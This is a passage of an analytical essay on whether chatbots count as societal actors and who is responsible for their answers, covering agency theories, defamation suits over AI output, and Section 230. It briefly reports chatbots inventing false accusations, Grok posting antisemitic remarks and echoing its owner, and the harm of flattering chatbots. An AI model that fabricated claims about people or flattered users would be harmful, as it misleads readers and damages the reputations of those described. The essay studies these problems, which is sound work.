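| Quality: operational opacity | Even its makers can't fully explain its outputs | A sentence about rents that nobody can trace to one cause |
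| Quality: infrastructural embeddedness | Institutions depend on it, so removing it is disruptive | A city office that can no longer answer residents without its chatbot |
| Capability: epistemic | It filters, ranks and interprets information | Choosing sources for an answer |
| Capability: decisional | It structures people's choices or determines outcomes | Naming some candidates in a race and leaving out others |
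| Capability: implementation | It acts without a person approving each case | Posting a reply on X |
| Capability: coordination | It steers many people's behaviour at once | Sending everyone who asks about voting to the same website |
| Capability: norm-setting | People adapt to what it rewards | Campaigns writing pages that chatbots can easily use |

Some of these features, such as opacity and built-in values, don't distinguish actors from tools. A model on a student's laptop has built-in values and is just as opaque as one that serves a whole country. Embeddedness is much more useful because it explains why people can't simply stop using a system they dislike.

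Markets, media and cultures also shape behaviour, but Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues don't count them as societal actors. They argue that a market emerges from the behaviour of many participants and can't initiate a decision or bear responsibility for one. They call the media an environment and culture a context. An AI system, by contrast, has particular algorithms, training data and uses, and people can address it as a distinct entity.

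Yet a market seems to meet all three conditions. A finance minister plans the budget around the bond market, treats a jump in interest rates as a judgment on it, and usually has nowhere else to borrow as much. Markets fail a fourth condition, which is that people must be able to attribute an output to one bounded thing. This condition is sensible, but it makes it harder to treat chatbots in general as an actor.

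### Seven cases

The definition gives clear results for some systems and mixed ones for others.

| Case | Do others arrange their conduct around it? | Do they treat its outputs as decisions? | Is it hard to bypass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ranking | Yes, especially publishers and shops | Publishers do, searchers seldom | For publishers, but not for searchers |
| Credit score | Yes | Yes | Yes, for most borrowers |
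| Newspaper | Politicians and companies do | Yes, as its editors' decisions | Only if it has few rivals |
| Model on one laptop | No | No | No |
| Private chatbot with 100 users | Usually not | Usually not | Usually not |
| The same chatbot with 100 million users | Yes, including people who don't use it | Sometimes | Partly, for the people it describes |
| Chatbot that replies in public threads | Sometimes | Often, by the people it judges | Within the thread, yes |

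A credit score best fits the definition of a societal actor because people pay bills early to raise their scores, lenders turn down applicants whose scores are too low, and an applicant usually can't ask a lender to ignore the score.

Whether a search ranking counts as a societal actor depends on who is affected. Someone who dislikes Google's results can try Bing in a few seconds, but a shop whose customers all use Google can't move them to Bing. The ranking is therefore a tool for the searcher but an actor for the shop, so a description of a system as a societal actor is incomplete unless it says for whom.

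A newspaper can also meet the definition. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, divides editorial authority into three parts: the right to decide what appears, recognition as a legitimate source of knowledge, and responsibility for the result. A newspaper has all three. A chatbot determines what appears in its answers, and many users accept those answers, but the chatbot can't take responsibility for a mistake.

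*The Digital Gorilla* would count a newspaper company as an enterprise, and nobody thinks the printed copy is an additional actor. The best reason to count a chatbot as an actor in addition to the company that runs it is that nobody at the company reads the chatbot's answer before the user does, whereas an editor can read an article before it goes to print.

A model running on one laptop meets none of the conditions for being a societal actor, even if a company runs an identical copy for millions of people. Whether a model counts as a societal actor therefore depends on how people use it, and no test of the model alone could establish it.

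Whether a chatbot counts as a societal actor depends less on how many people use it than on whether other people have to adapt to it. If a landlords' association runs a chatbot to answer its 100 members' questions about leases and repairs, nobody else has to know it exists. But if the 100 users are housing officers who must follow its advice on which families get a flat, every family on the waiting list has to supply whatever the chatbot requires, so it meets the definition.

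A chatbot with 100 million users affects outsiders even if nobody has to use it. Publishers already sign licensing deals or block crawlers because of chatbots, and propagandists build websites for them. Both groups are arranging their conduct around chatbots, but the other two conditions fit less well because most answers are information that users can ignore.

An omission can affect the person omitted as a decision would. If a popular chatbot leaves a candidate off its list, she can't appeal or make voters ask a different chatbot. But she can reach them through newspapers, leaflets and visits, because few voters depend on chatbots alone. If half of them did, the chatbot would count as a societal actor from her position, even though each voter could still switch.

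Public replies come closer to the definition. Someone whose post Grok calls false didn't ask for its opinion and can't replace it with another chatbot in that thread. They have to answer, delete the post or let the verdict stand. Migliarini and colleagues found that users often call on Grok as an arbiter, but most of its replies get few views. The people it judges can usually ignore those replies, though that is harder when a million people have read one.

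### Switching products, and chatbots as a class

Being able to switch helps only if the alternatives differ. A conservative who leaves ChatGPT because of its slant gains little by moving to another chatbot that leans the same way. If he goes back to a search engine, he may find an AI summary above the links.

Consulting more chatbots helps a voter less if the chatbots share sources and training documents. Suppose each of four chatbots leaves a minor candidate off its list one time in five, and a voter asks all four. If the omissions are independent, the chance that all four leave the candidate out is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or one in 625. If the chatbots rely on the same page and always make the same omission, the chance is 0.2, which is 125 times as high. These numbers are invented, and real chatbots fall somewhere between the two cases.

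In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues allow a "class of systems" to count as an actor if it meets their criteria. They also mention research suggesting that different language models may develop similar internal representations, but similarity doesn't make several products one entity. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok belong to rival companies, and no single decision can change them all. Together they resemble a market, which the paper excludes for this reason.

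The claim that chatbots are societal actors faces a serious problem if a societal actor must be a bounded entity that people can't easily avoid. Most users can easily avoid any single chatbot, and although chatbots as a group may become hard to avoid, the group isn't a bounded entity. If every chatbot in a country shared a slant, citizens might be unable to escape it, but the slant would be part of their environment and not the act of any one system.

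The definition works better when many products run on one developer's model. A school's tutor, a bank's assistant and a property website's chatbot may look unrelated, but one update to the model can change all three, and someone who switches between them still gets answers from the same model. Such a class of products could count as one actor, provided the people it affects have no good alternative.

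### Three older accounts of agency

In *Reassembling the social*, the sociologist Bruno Latour (2005) defines an actor much more broadly, as anything that changes a situation by making a difference to what others do. He uses the word "actant" for something that makes a difference but doesn't yet have a definite shape in people's accounts. His examples include kettles, baskets and speed bumps. A speed bump takes part in the action because drivers slow down for it, although Latour stresses that taking part in an action isn't the same as determining it.

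In a dialogue in Latour's book, a professor tells a student that tools are never "mere" tools, because "they always modify the goals you had in mind". The resident who wants a rent cap because of her mother's eviction, and ends up sending a letter about fairness, is an example. In this sense every chatbot is an actor, including the one on a laptop, and so is a pen. Latour's account is useful for noticing what a tool contributes, but not for identifying the few systems that hold power over people.

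In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders set three conditions for agency. An agent must be interactive (it and its environment affect each other), autonomous (it can change its own state without an immediate outside stimulus) and adaptable (experience can change the rules by which it responds). Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer takes into account.

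Chatbots are interactive. They have little autonomy if they only respond to questions, but more if they work through long tasks by themselves. Adaptability depends most on the level of abstraction. A chatbot adjusts to earlier messages, and stored notes can carry the adjustment into later conversations, but its weights usually stay the same until the developer trains it again. An observer who counts that training as part of the system will find the system highly adaptable, but must then also count the company's engineers as part of it.

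Floridi and Sanders's account can be broader or narrower than that of *The Digital Gorilla*, depending on the system. Under their account, a program that teaches itself a board game could be an agent even if only its programmer has heard of it, but a fixed formula for credit scores couldn't, although it may determine who gets a mortgage.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit describe an agent as something that represents how things are, has motivations about how they should be, and can act on both. An organised group can meet these conditions, and can even hold a position that most of its members reject. For example, three newspaper editors might agree to endorse a rent cap only if it protects tenants and doesn't harm construction. If they vote on each condition separately, both can win a majority even though two of the three editors oppose the cap.

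| Editor | Does it protect tenants? | Does it leave construction unharmed? | Should we endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority of editors accepts both reasons for endorsing the cap but rejects endorsing it. To avoid contradicting itself, the newspaper must overrule the majority on at least one question. Its position is then its own and isn't just a count of its editors' opinions.

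A chatbot also combines many people's opinions, but it may have no procedure that makes the results consistent. The research on state media found that the same model can give different assessments of China's government in Chinese and in English, though training can reduce such differences. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* treats companies and AI systems as parallel cases of non-human, goal-directed agents. A system that plans a trip and rebooks when a flight is full behaves as if it has a goal. It fits List's description better than a chatbot explaining rent caps, because its goal is easier to identify.

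Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) adds conditions that chatbots meet less well. The members of a group agent must accept the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or a constructed voice, through which the group can make and honour commitments. A chatbot can write "I won't make that mistake again", but the sentence doesn't bind it in its next conversation. The company can make that promise and keep it by changing the chatbot. By this standard, the company is the agent and the chatbot is at most its voice.

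### Slanted, influential or an actor

Being neutral, influencing people and being a societal actor are separate properties. A chatbot can have any one of them without the other two.

Suppose someone instructs a model on a laptop to praise one party in every answer and then forgets about it. The chatbot is slanted, but it doesn't change anyone's mind and nobody has to take account of it.

An AI system can also influence people without slant or power. Argyle, Bail and colleagues used one to make political arguments more considerate. It made people more tolerant of their opponents, but it favoured neither side, and participants could ignore its suggestions.

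A chatbot can also be a societal actor without taking sides or influencing public discourse. Imagine that a city replaces the clerk who checks applications for housing benefit with a chatbot. It asks everybody for the same documents as the clerk did and rejects the same incomplete forms, and there is no other way to apply. The chatbot meets the definition of a societal actor because applicants have to gather what it asks for and accept its rejections as decisions. But it favours nobody, and people believe and say what they would have if the clerk had stayed.

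Evidence about one property therefore can't settle whether a system has the others. A left-wing lean in a test doesn't show that any reader moved left, and a shift in readers' views during an experiment doesn't show that they depend on the chatbot. The properties can also reinforce each other, because a slant matters more if people can't avoid the system that has it.

### Is AI just another technology?

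The best-known case against treating AI as an actor is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject the idea that AI itself determines its future. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, so calling AI "normal" doesn't mean it is unimportant.

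Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change one's environment. A highly capable system doesn't automatically have power, because people decide what to connect it to and what to let it do. They can audit it before they use it, monitor it, give it access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor think such methods can keep people in control without anyone approving every output.

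They also argue that people take much longer to depend on a technology than to try it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. Those figures are old, but there is a similar gap in news use. Many more people have tried getting news from chatbots than call AI their main source. A chatbot can therefore have 100 million users long before those users would find it hard to give up.

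In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that a normal technology can have unpredictable effects on society. They note that the harm from chatbots that flatter users surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections hadn't materialised. Their position isn't an argument for leaving chatbots alone, since, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, it doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as misinformation.

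This case is strong against the claim that AI systems have escaped human control, but weaker against Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' definition, which requires only that the people affected can't easily avoid a system. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that we can remain in control depends on who "we" are. xAI can audit and change Grok, but a Nigerian presidential candidate whom Grok ranks below his rival can't.

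*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) objects to a different part of the idea. It compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information others have gathered. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. A language model similarly condenses an enormous collection of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers.

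Farrell and colleagues think chatbots seem like agents because people find large social systems hard to understand and so turn them into characters, as storytellers have always done. They call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, adds that people have long treated bureaucracies, nations and even markets as individual agents, although none of them has intentions.

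How people treat a system is a weak basis for calling it an actor. When people say that "the markets punished the minister", their words aren't evidence that markets punish anyone. Users' arguments with Grok are equally weak evidence that Grok is an actor. Supporters of the definition need to show that people can't avoid the system, which doesn't depend on how anyone talks about it.

A social technology can still be a societal actor. A benefits office is a bureaucracy, so Farrell and colleagues would call it a social technology, and it also makes decisions that applicants can't avoid. The more important difference between the office and a chatbot is that the office has officials who can explain and reverse a decision.

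Farrell and colleagues also contrast large models with intelligent agents, which can act on a changing world, revise their beliefs and form new goals. That contrast has weakened since they wrote in March 2025, because many models now carry out long tasks with little supervision. This change matters for List and Pettit's account of agency, but much less for *The Digital Gorilla*, since even a fixed formula for credit scores can meet its definition.

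The two objections differ. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell writes that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about AI's possible social consequences. His approach draws attention to the people whose text and work a chatbot depends on, while theirs draws attention to the people who deploy and control it. Someone examining a chatbot's slanted answer about rents would want to know about both groups.

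### An owner who rewrites the chatbot overnight

A chatbot is hardest to count as a societal actor when its owner can change its answers at will, as Musk did with Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilization. It seems odd to call something a power in society if one man can reverse its position overnight.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues offer a partial answer by counting ownership, control of training data and limits on capability among the checks that enterprises have on AI. Actors often have such checks on one another. Shareholders can replace a company's directors, and a parliament can abolish an agency, but the company and the agency are still actors.

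The comparison with companies and agencies isn't quite right, however. New directors inherit a company's contracts and debts, and an agency's staff can object to its abolition. Grok's earlier answer placed no obligation on Musk, and Grok couldn't object to the change.

An AI system can be a societal actor even if its owner can override it. In 2020 the UK government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign grades. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, the algorithm systematically downgraded students from disadvantaged schools, and public outcry forced the government to return to teachers' assessments. Until then, the algorithm was a tool for the government, which could override it at any time, but a societal actor for a student who needed a certain grade for university and had no such power.

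The same is true of Grok. Musk can override it, but a user whose post it calls false in a busy thread can't. The British example also shows the limits of calling the system an actor, because the protests succeeded by reaching the government, which had chosen the algorithm and could drop it.

The main reason to regard the company as the actor and the chatbot as its voice is that only the company can explain what went wrong or promise to prevent it. When Grok posted antisemitic remarks, members of Congress wrote to xAI, which apologised and changed the prompt. Grok 4 also searched for Musk's opinions before answering some questions, much as a spokesperson would.

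But a spokesperson normally knows the company's position and tries to express it. Grok often contradicted Musk, and xAI's changes to its prompts moved some answers further from his views. Nobody at xAI had chosen those answers. The word "voice" is accurate for an answer the owner has picked and rewritten. For the rest, the company decided to publish whatever the model produced, without knowing what that would be.

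The company therefore fits the term "actor" better than the chatbot does, even when it didn't intend a particular answer. It chose to release the chatbot to the public, it can change or withdraw it, and it can make commitments. Calling the chatbot an actor as well is useful if it draws attention to people who never chose the chatbot but have to live with its answers, and harmful if it lets the company present its own product as a separate party.

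The view that the company is the actor is hardest to defend for models that anyone can download. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer can't change them all at once or take them back. But somebody still runs each copy and can change its instructions or switch it off. Control has passed from the developer to many operators, and someone harmed by one of the copies may find it much harder to work out which operator to contact.

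## Who answers for what a chatbot says

When a chatbot's answer harms somebody, asking who is responsible can mean asking who caused the answer, who deserves blame for it, who has to pay for the harm or stop it, or who has to explain what happened.

Suppose Ruth Keller is running for governor, and a million voters ask a popular chatbot about her. Most of them read that she missed 40 votes in her last year as a legislator, that taxes rose under two budgets she supported, and that property developers are among her biggest donors. All of this is true, but the chatbot leaves out that she missed the votes during cancer treatment, and that her opponent supported the same budgets and has the same donors. Nobody at the company wanted to hurt her. The chatbot's search tool favours short pages that are easy to quote, and her opponent's campaign had written a lot of them.

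| Kind of accountability | What it depends on | Who has it in Keller's case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Whether the answer would have been different without someone's act | The rival campaign, the engineers who tuned the search, the raters who preferred short answers |
| Moral responsibility | Whether someone could have foreseen and prevented the harm, and should have | The company, if its tests showed such slants or if it ran no tests |
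| Legal liability | Whether a legal rule makes someone pay, stop or correct the answer | Probably nobody, under defamation law |
| Duty to explain | Whether someone has the records and the position to give reasons | The company, even if it did nothing wrong |

A rater who preferred short answers helped cause the slant but hardly deserves blame for it. The rival campaign contributed more, but campaigns are allowed to publish pages that are true but one-sided. An explanation now is probably worth more to Keller than damages two years later, because she needs to find out why the answers omit her illness and get the company to fix them before the election.

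Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) quotes two opposing views. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the UK government, thinks a chatbot's text depends so heavily on the user's prompts that it is hard to see how an engineer could be liable for it. Tanya Goodin, who runs an ethics consultancy, says AI developers should take responsibility because they design and build the chatbot and choose its training data. Hall's argument is a good one when a user has coaxed a chatbot into writing something vile, but it is much weaker when a million voters ask an ordinary question and get the same slant. The two may disagree less than they seem to, because Hall is talking about individual engineers and Goodin is talking about companies.

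### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He called this a responsibility gap. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person can foresee its behaviour and control it.
2. Some machines learn rules that nobody wrote, so their makers and operators can't always foresee or control what they do.
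3. For some of the harm these machines cause, no person therefore meets the conditions for responsibility.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

Matthias thought that society would have to face this gap or give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic.

The second step describes chatbots well, since nobody at the company wrote the sentences about Keller or could have predicted them word for word. But the first step is ambiguous. If responsibility requires foreseeing the exact answer, hardly anyone is responsible for anything a chatbot writes. If it requires foreseeing only the kind of answer, the company is often responsible, because it can test how its chatbot describes candidates before an election. A restaurant owner who never cleans his kitchen can't predict which customer will fall ill, but we would still hold him responsible.

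One possible reply to Matthias is to close the gap by assigning duties in advance. A law could require the company to test its answers about candidates, investigate complaints within a day and compensate people it harms, even if it was careful. Many countries already make owners of dangerous animals pay compensation on this basis. Such a rule settles who pays but not who deserves blame, because people can owe compensation for accidents that weren't their fault. Closing one gap can also leave others open. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four in 2021, which concern blame, people's ability to explain their actions to those affected, officials' accountability to the public, and people's sense of a duty to prevent harm.

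Another reply is that there is no responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including asking for reasons and imposing penalties, and that people can adapt these practices to new technology. The people who release a chatbot also choose to do so knowing that nobody can fully predict it and that some of its answers will be bad. If they took every sensible precaution, a person harmed by one of those answers may simply have had bad luck, like a careful farmer whose barn is struck by lightning. Nobody would be to blame, but that would not mean there was a gap in responsibility.

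This second reply is convincing for a company that trains and runs its own chatbot, but less so when one company trains the model, another writes the system prompt and a third supplies the search results. Each may have taken reasonable care with its own part even though the combination treats Keller unfairly. In such cases, assigning duties in advance works better than looking for a culprit. It also helps when somebody may well be to blame but only the company has the records that would show it, a problem that is easy to mistake for a responsibility gap.

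### Does calling the chatbot an actor let the company off?

If some AI systems are societal actors, meaning that people must adapt their behavior to them and can't easily avoid them, a company might try to blame its chatbot for a bad answer. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues don't want this, and they criticize corporate law for letting firms use AI widely without making clear who is responsible when the AI in effect makes the decisions.

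The history of companies suggests that holding a new kind of actor responsible needn't excuse the people involved. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway company, the New York Central, for paying illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The jury had convicted both the company and its assistant traffic manager.

But company law also protects shareholders, who normally lose no more than they invested, even if the company can't pay its victims. That is easier to accept because a company has property of its own, and its officers can testify and go to prison. A chatbot has no money for damages and loses nothing when a court fines it. If it could be liable instead of the company, Keller might win her case but be unable to collect any damages.

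In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket. The airline then refused the discount because its rules required him to ask before the flight. Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. According to the tribunal's summary, the airline described the chatbot as a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions". In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. As Index on Censorship reports, Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

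According to a post on Techdirt's *negligence* page, the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, took a similar view of hacking in August 2026. It ruled that when an AI agent gets into a computer system, a person does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. The hard part is working out which person. Likewise, even when xAI blamed an employee or old instructions for Grok's posts, it placed the fault inside the company.

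Calling a chatbot a "societal actor" does no harm in court if it only gives companies extra duties, but it would harm victims if they had to sue the chatbot instead of the company.

### Whose statement was it?

Moffatt had a contract with the company whose chatbot misled him. Most people a chatbot describes have no contract with the company behind it and have to rely on defamation law. Defamation is a false statement about an identifiable person or company that reaches someone else and damages the subject's reputation. In the US, public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

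The best-known case began in May 2023, when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the group's money. The accusation was invented, and Riehl worked that out within 90 minutes. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT's output didn't count as publication, that Riehl couldn't have understood it as defamatory, and that Walters couldn't show actual malice. OpenAI had also told users in its terms of use to take "ultimate responsibility" for anything they published. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds. Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors, so a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Walters hadn't shown negligence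 or actual malice. He had admitted that he suffered no damage.

The decision doesn't rule out treating ChatGPT's words as OpenAI's. On negligence, the judge considered what "a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position" would have done, and found that Walters had offered no evidence of this. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would invent facts. The judge replied that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Under the decision, a company in Georgia isn't negligent merely because it can foresee that its chatbot will make errors.

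Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the case so weak that it offers few lessons. He notes that if warnings are enough to defeat such claims, few will remain viable. He also notes that OpenAI, as the market leader, more or less sets the standard of care by which courts would judge it. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, doubts that the argument about warnings will last, because the more people trust chatbots, the harder it becomes to argue that a reasonable user wouldn't have believed one.

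Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a better case than Walters. It sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Anyone thinking of buying solar panels could have seen the claim, and many would have had no reason to doubt it. If the court doesn't treat Wolf River as a public figure, the company may also need to prove only negligence. Google answered that "mistakes can happen" with new technology and that it had acted quickly to fix this one. But PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the claim still appeared in a search on 11 November 2025. The case was unresolved at that point, so the court had not decided whose statement the summary was.

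The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has sued two companies. He sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A Meta executive apologised, and the two sides settled in August, so no court ruled on whose statement the false claim was. After the settlement, Starbuck advised Meta on bias in AI.

Starbuck's case against Google has gone further. He complains of 22 answers from August to October 2025, including claims that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that any of them are true. It asked a Delaware court to dismiss the case, arguing that he hadn't properly alleged that anyone else received the answers, that Google acted with actual malice, or that he suffered damage. For this motion, Google accepted that AI output can be defamatory.

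In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case. Her opinion in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) distinguishes it from Walters, in which the court ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence. At this early stage, Starbuck needed only a claim that could possibly succeed, so the judge accepted some doubtful allegations, such as Google's AI "admitting" that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Chatbots usually have no access to such figures and often make them up, so this allegation may fail at the next stage.

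Starbuck's warnings to Google could matter more. He complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and Google's lawyers had received two letters from him before the chatbot gave the first of the 22 answers. Under US law, a plaintiff must show actual malice in the people at a company who were responsible for the publication. This could produce a responsibility gap in court, since normally nobody at Google reads an answer before the user does. A complaint can close that gap, because the responsible staff can't plead ignorance once they know the chatbot is spreading a false claim and are able to stop it. Adams thought it possible that Google's legal department included those people, and left the question for later. The ruling does not decide whose statements the answers were, because Google didn't contest the point.

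A court in Munich did decide that question in May 2026. Two related publishing companies had found that searching for one of them with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It linked them to unrelated companies and cited a law firm's article that didn't mention them. Their lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process the complaint at that address. The lawyers then used its online form, but Google didn't ask for more information until 24 February.

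Google argued that it was only displaying other people's content, as a search engine does, and was therefore liable only for obvious violations that somebody had reported. LG München I (2026) rejected this argument for the AI overviews because they had their own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court considered the statements Google's own, since only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. Otherwise, it reasoned, the publishers would have had nobody to sue over a false claim that wasn't obviously unlawful, because the owners of the linked websites had never made it.

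Google also argued that users know they should check the links. The court answered that authors remain liable for false statements even when readers can check them, just as a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The Georgia court treated warnings in nearly the opposite way, though Riehl had recognized that the answer was false, while the Munich court was considering people who read quickly.

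The court ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. This kind of order doesn't require fault, so the publishers didn't have to show what anyone at Google knew. The order is provisional, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Google will appeal. The court accepted that Google can rely on freedom of expression, but gave it less weight because the text came from an algorithm and didn't express anybody's conviction. ASIS wrongly reports that the court denied AI statements any protection as free speech.

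Four days later a Berlin court reached a different result. It rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI summaries, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other websites and that the search company only provides the technical framework. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, finds the Berlin court's approach more realistic. But the court's argument works only if the summary matches its sources. Readers' understanding that an overview summarises other websites is no reason to treat Google as a mere messenger for a claim that none of those websites made.

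### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

American companies may have a defence that neither German court had to consider. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what other people post. If a user lies about Keller on X, she can generally sue the user but not X. The protection covers only information from "another" content provider, and the law treats anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information as a provider of it. Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot therefore depends on whether the company is partly responsible for creating the chatbot's answers.

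Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, told Reason, a libertarian magazine, in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates content that somebody later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense." The magazine also asks whether a company is responsible for content merely because its AI created it. Someone who thinks the law should protect AI companies can argue that the facts come from other people's websites, the request comes from the user, and the company supplies only general-purpose software.

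That argument is strongest for an overview that copies a sentence from a newspaper, because such an overview does little more than an ordinary search result. It is weakest for the accusation against Walters, because no other provider had supplied it. The answer about Keller falls in between, because all its facts came from other people's pages but the chatbot selected and combined them. US courts have often protected websites that select and rank what others post, so Section 230 might give companies more protection against complaints about slant than against complaints about invented facts.

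Two rulings from March 2026 support this, although both cases were about fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese shares, not a chatbot's answers to questions. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the court in *Bouck v. Meta* rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because its generative AI had allegedly helped to write the advertisements. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs focused on how Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the defence succeeded. The court later dismissed *Bouck* anyway, under federal securities law.

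Grok's replies on X make the distinction between hosting content and generating it harder to apply, because the same company hosts users' posts and generates verdicts on them. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, notes that when someone challenges information in such a thread, the platform itself may have produced it. X could have a good defence for a user's post but a poor one for Grok's reply to it.

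Google didn't use Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, so that ruling doesn't help answer the question. The law has also become less valuable to companies. According to Techdirt's *section 230* page, the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that it is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Companies may now have to spend more on lawyers even in cases they eventually win. The law firm Quinn Emanuel sees a change in how plaintiffs frame their claims rather than a wholesale retreat from Section 230.

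### Why individual claims miss slant

Even without Section 230, Keller would probably lose. Starbuck can point to a sentence about a shooting and prove that the shooting never happened, but every sentence about Keller is true. The Munich court noted that people must normally put up with true statements of fact, even harmful ones. It also refused to ban a conclusion that readers might have drawn from the overviews. An implied claim can be unlawful only if it is a claim of fact and readers can hardly avoid drawing it. Otherwise, anyone who wrote about a person would have to rule out every possible inference. A voter who reads about 40 missed votes may conclude that Keller is lazy, but that is an opinion, and other voters may draw no conclusion at all.

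Much of the unfairness also doesn't appear in any single answer. Suppose the chatbot mentions missed votes in 90 of 100 answers about Keller but in only 30 of 100 about her opponent, who missed just as many. Each answer would be defensible, since a short summary has to leave something out. Only someone who compares all 200 can see the slant, but defamation law deals with particular statements. Even when a statement is false, Tedone points out, it is hard to establish how many people saw it if answers differ between users. English law also requires proof of serious harm to the person's reputation, which is difficult if few users read or believed the statement.

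Proving the effect on the election would be harder still. Suppose 1,000 of the million voters switched from Keller to her opponent because of the chatbot, and she lost by 1,500 votes. Each switch takes a vote from her and gives one to him, so the chatbot shifted the margin by 2,000 votes, and without it she would have won by 500. But only one in every 1,000 voters who asked the chatbot switched because of it. No survey could reliably detect so small an effect, and few of those who switched could say what had changed their minds. If several chatbots had the same slant, each company could also argue that its own share was too small to matter.

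Sometimes nobody has a legal claim. If a chatbot leaves a candidate off a list, she can't sue over a false statement, because it made no statement about her. A chatbot that favours rent caps in millions of answers may mislead every reader a little without defaming anyone. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues similarly criticise rules that give individuals rights to transparency and redress. They argue that such rules divide harm into separate violations, each with its own victim, and leave little room to challenge how an AI system changes public debate as a whole.

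Individual lawsuits can still help people who aren't part of them. If Starbuck's case continues, Google may have to hand over records of how it handles complaints, and a company that changes its procedures after losing to one person will probably change them for everyone. Courts also have good reason to require a false statement. A judge who could punish a true but slanted account of Keller would have to decide what counts as a fair account of a politician, and many voters wouldn't trust a judge to do that during an election campaign. Lawfare considers whether laws on deceptive business practices and systemic risk might be more suitable, since a regulator can examine a whole service without having to find someone harmed by a single answer.

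## What the law can require

A regulator that compared all 200 answers about Keller and her opponent could find the slant even if every sentence were true. Its options would then depend on what the law requires of the company. The table lists five approaches. A government that wanted flattering answers could abuse any of them.

| Approach | What it demands | Who judges compliance | How a hostile government could abuse it |
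|---|---|---|---|
| Required neutrality | Answers that favour no side | A regulator or purchasing agency | Define its own views as neutral |
| Ban on undisclosed steering | No hidden aims that conflict with what the company has promised | A consumer regulator, then the courts | Investigate only its opponents' aims |
| Disclosure | Publication of the chatbot's instructions and of governments' requests | Anyone who reads them, with a regulator to check that they are complete | Search the instructions for views it dislikes and threaten the company |
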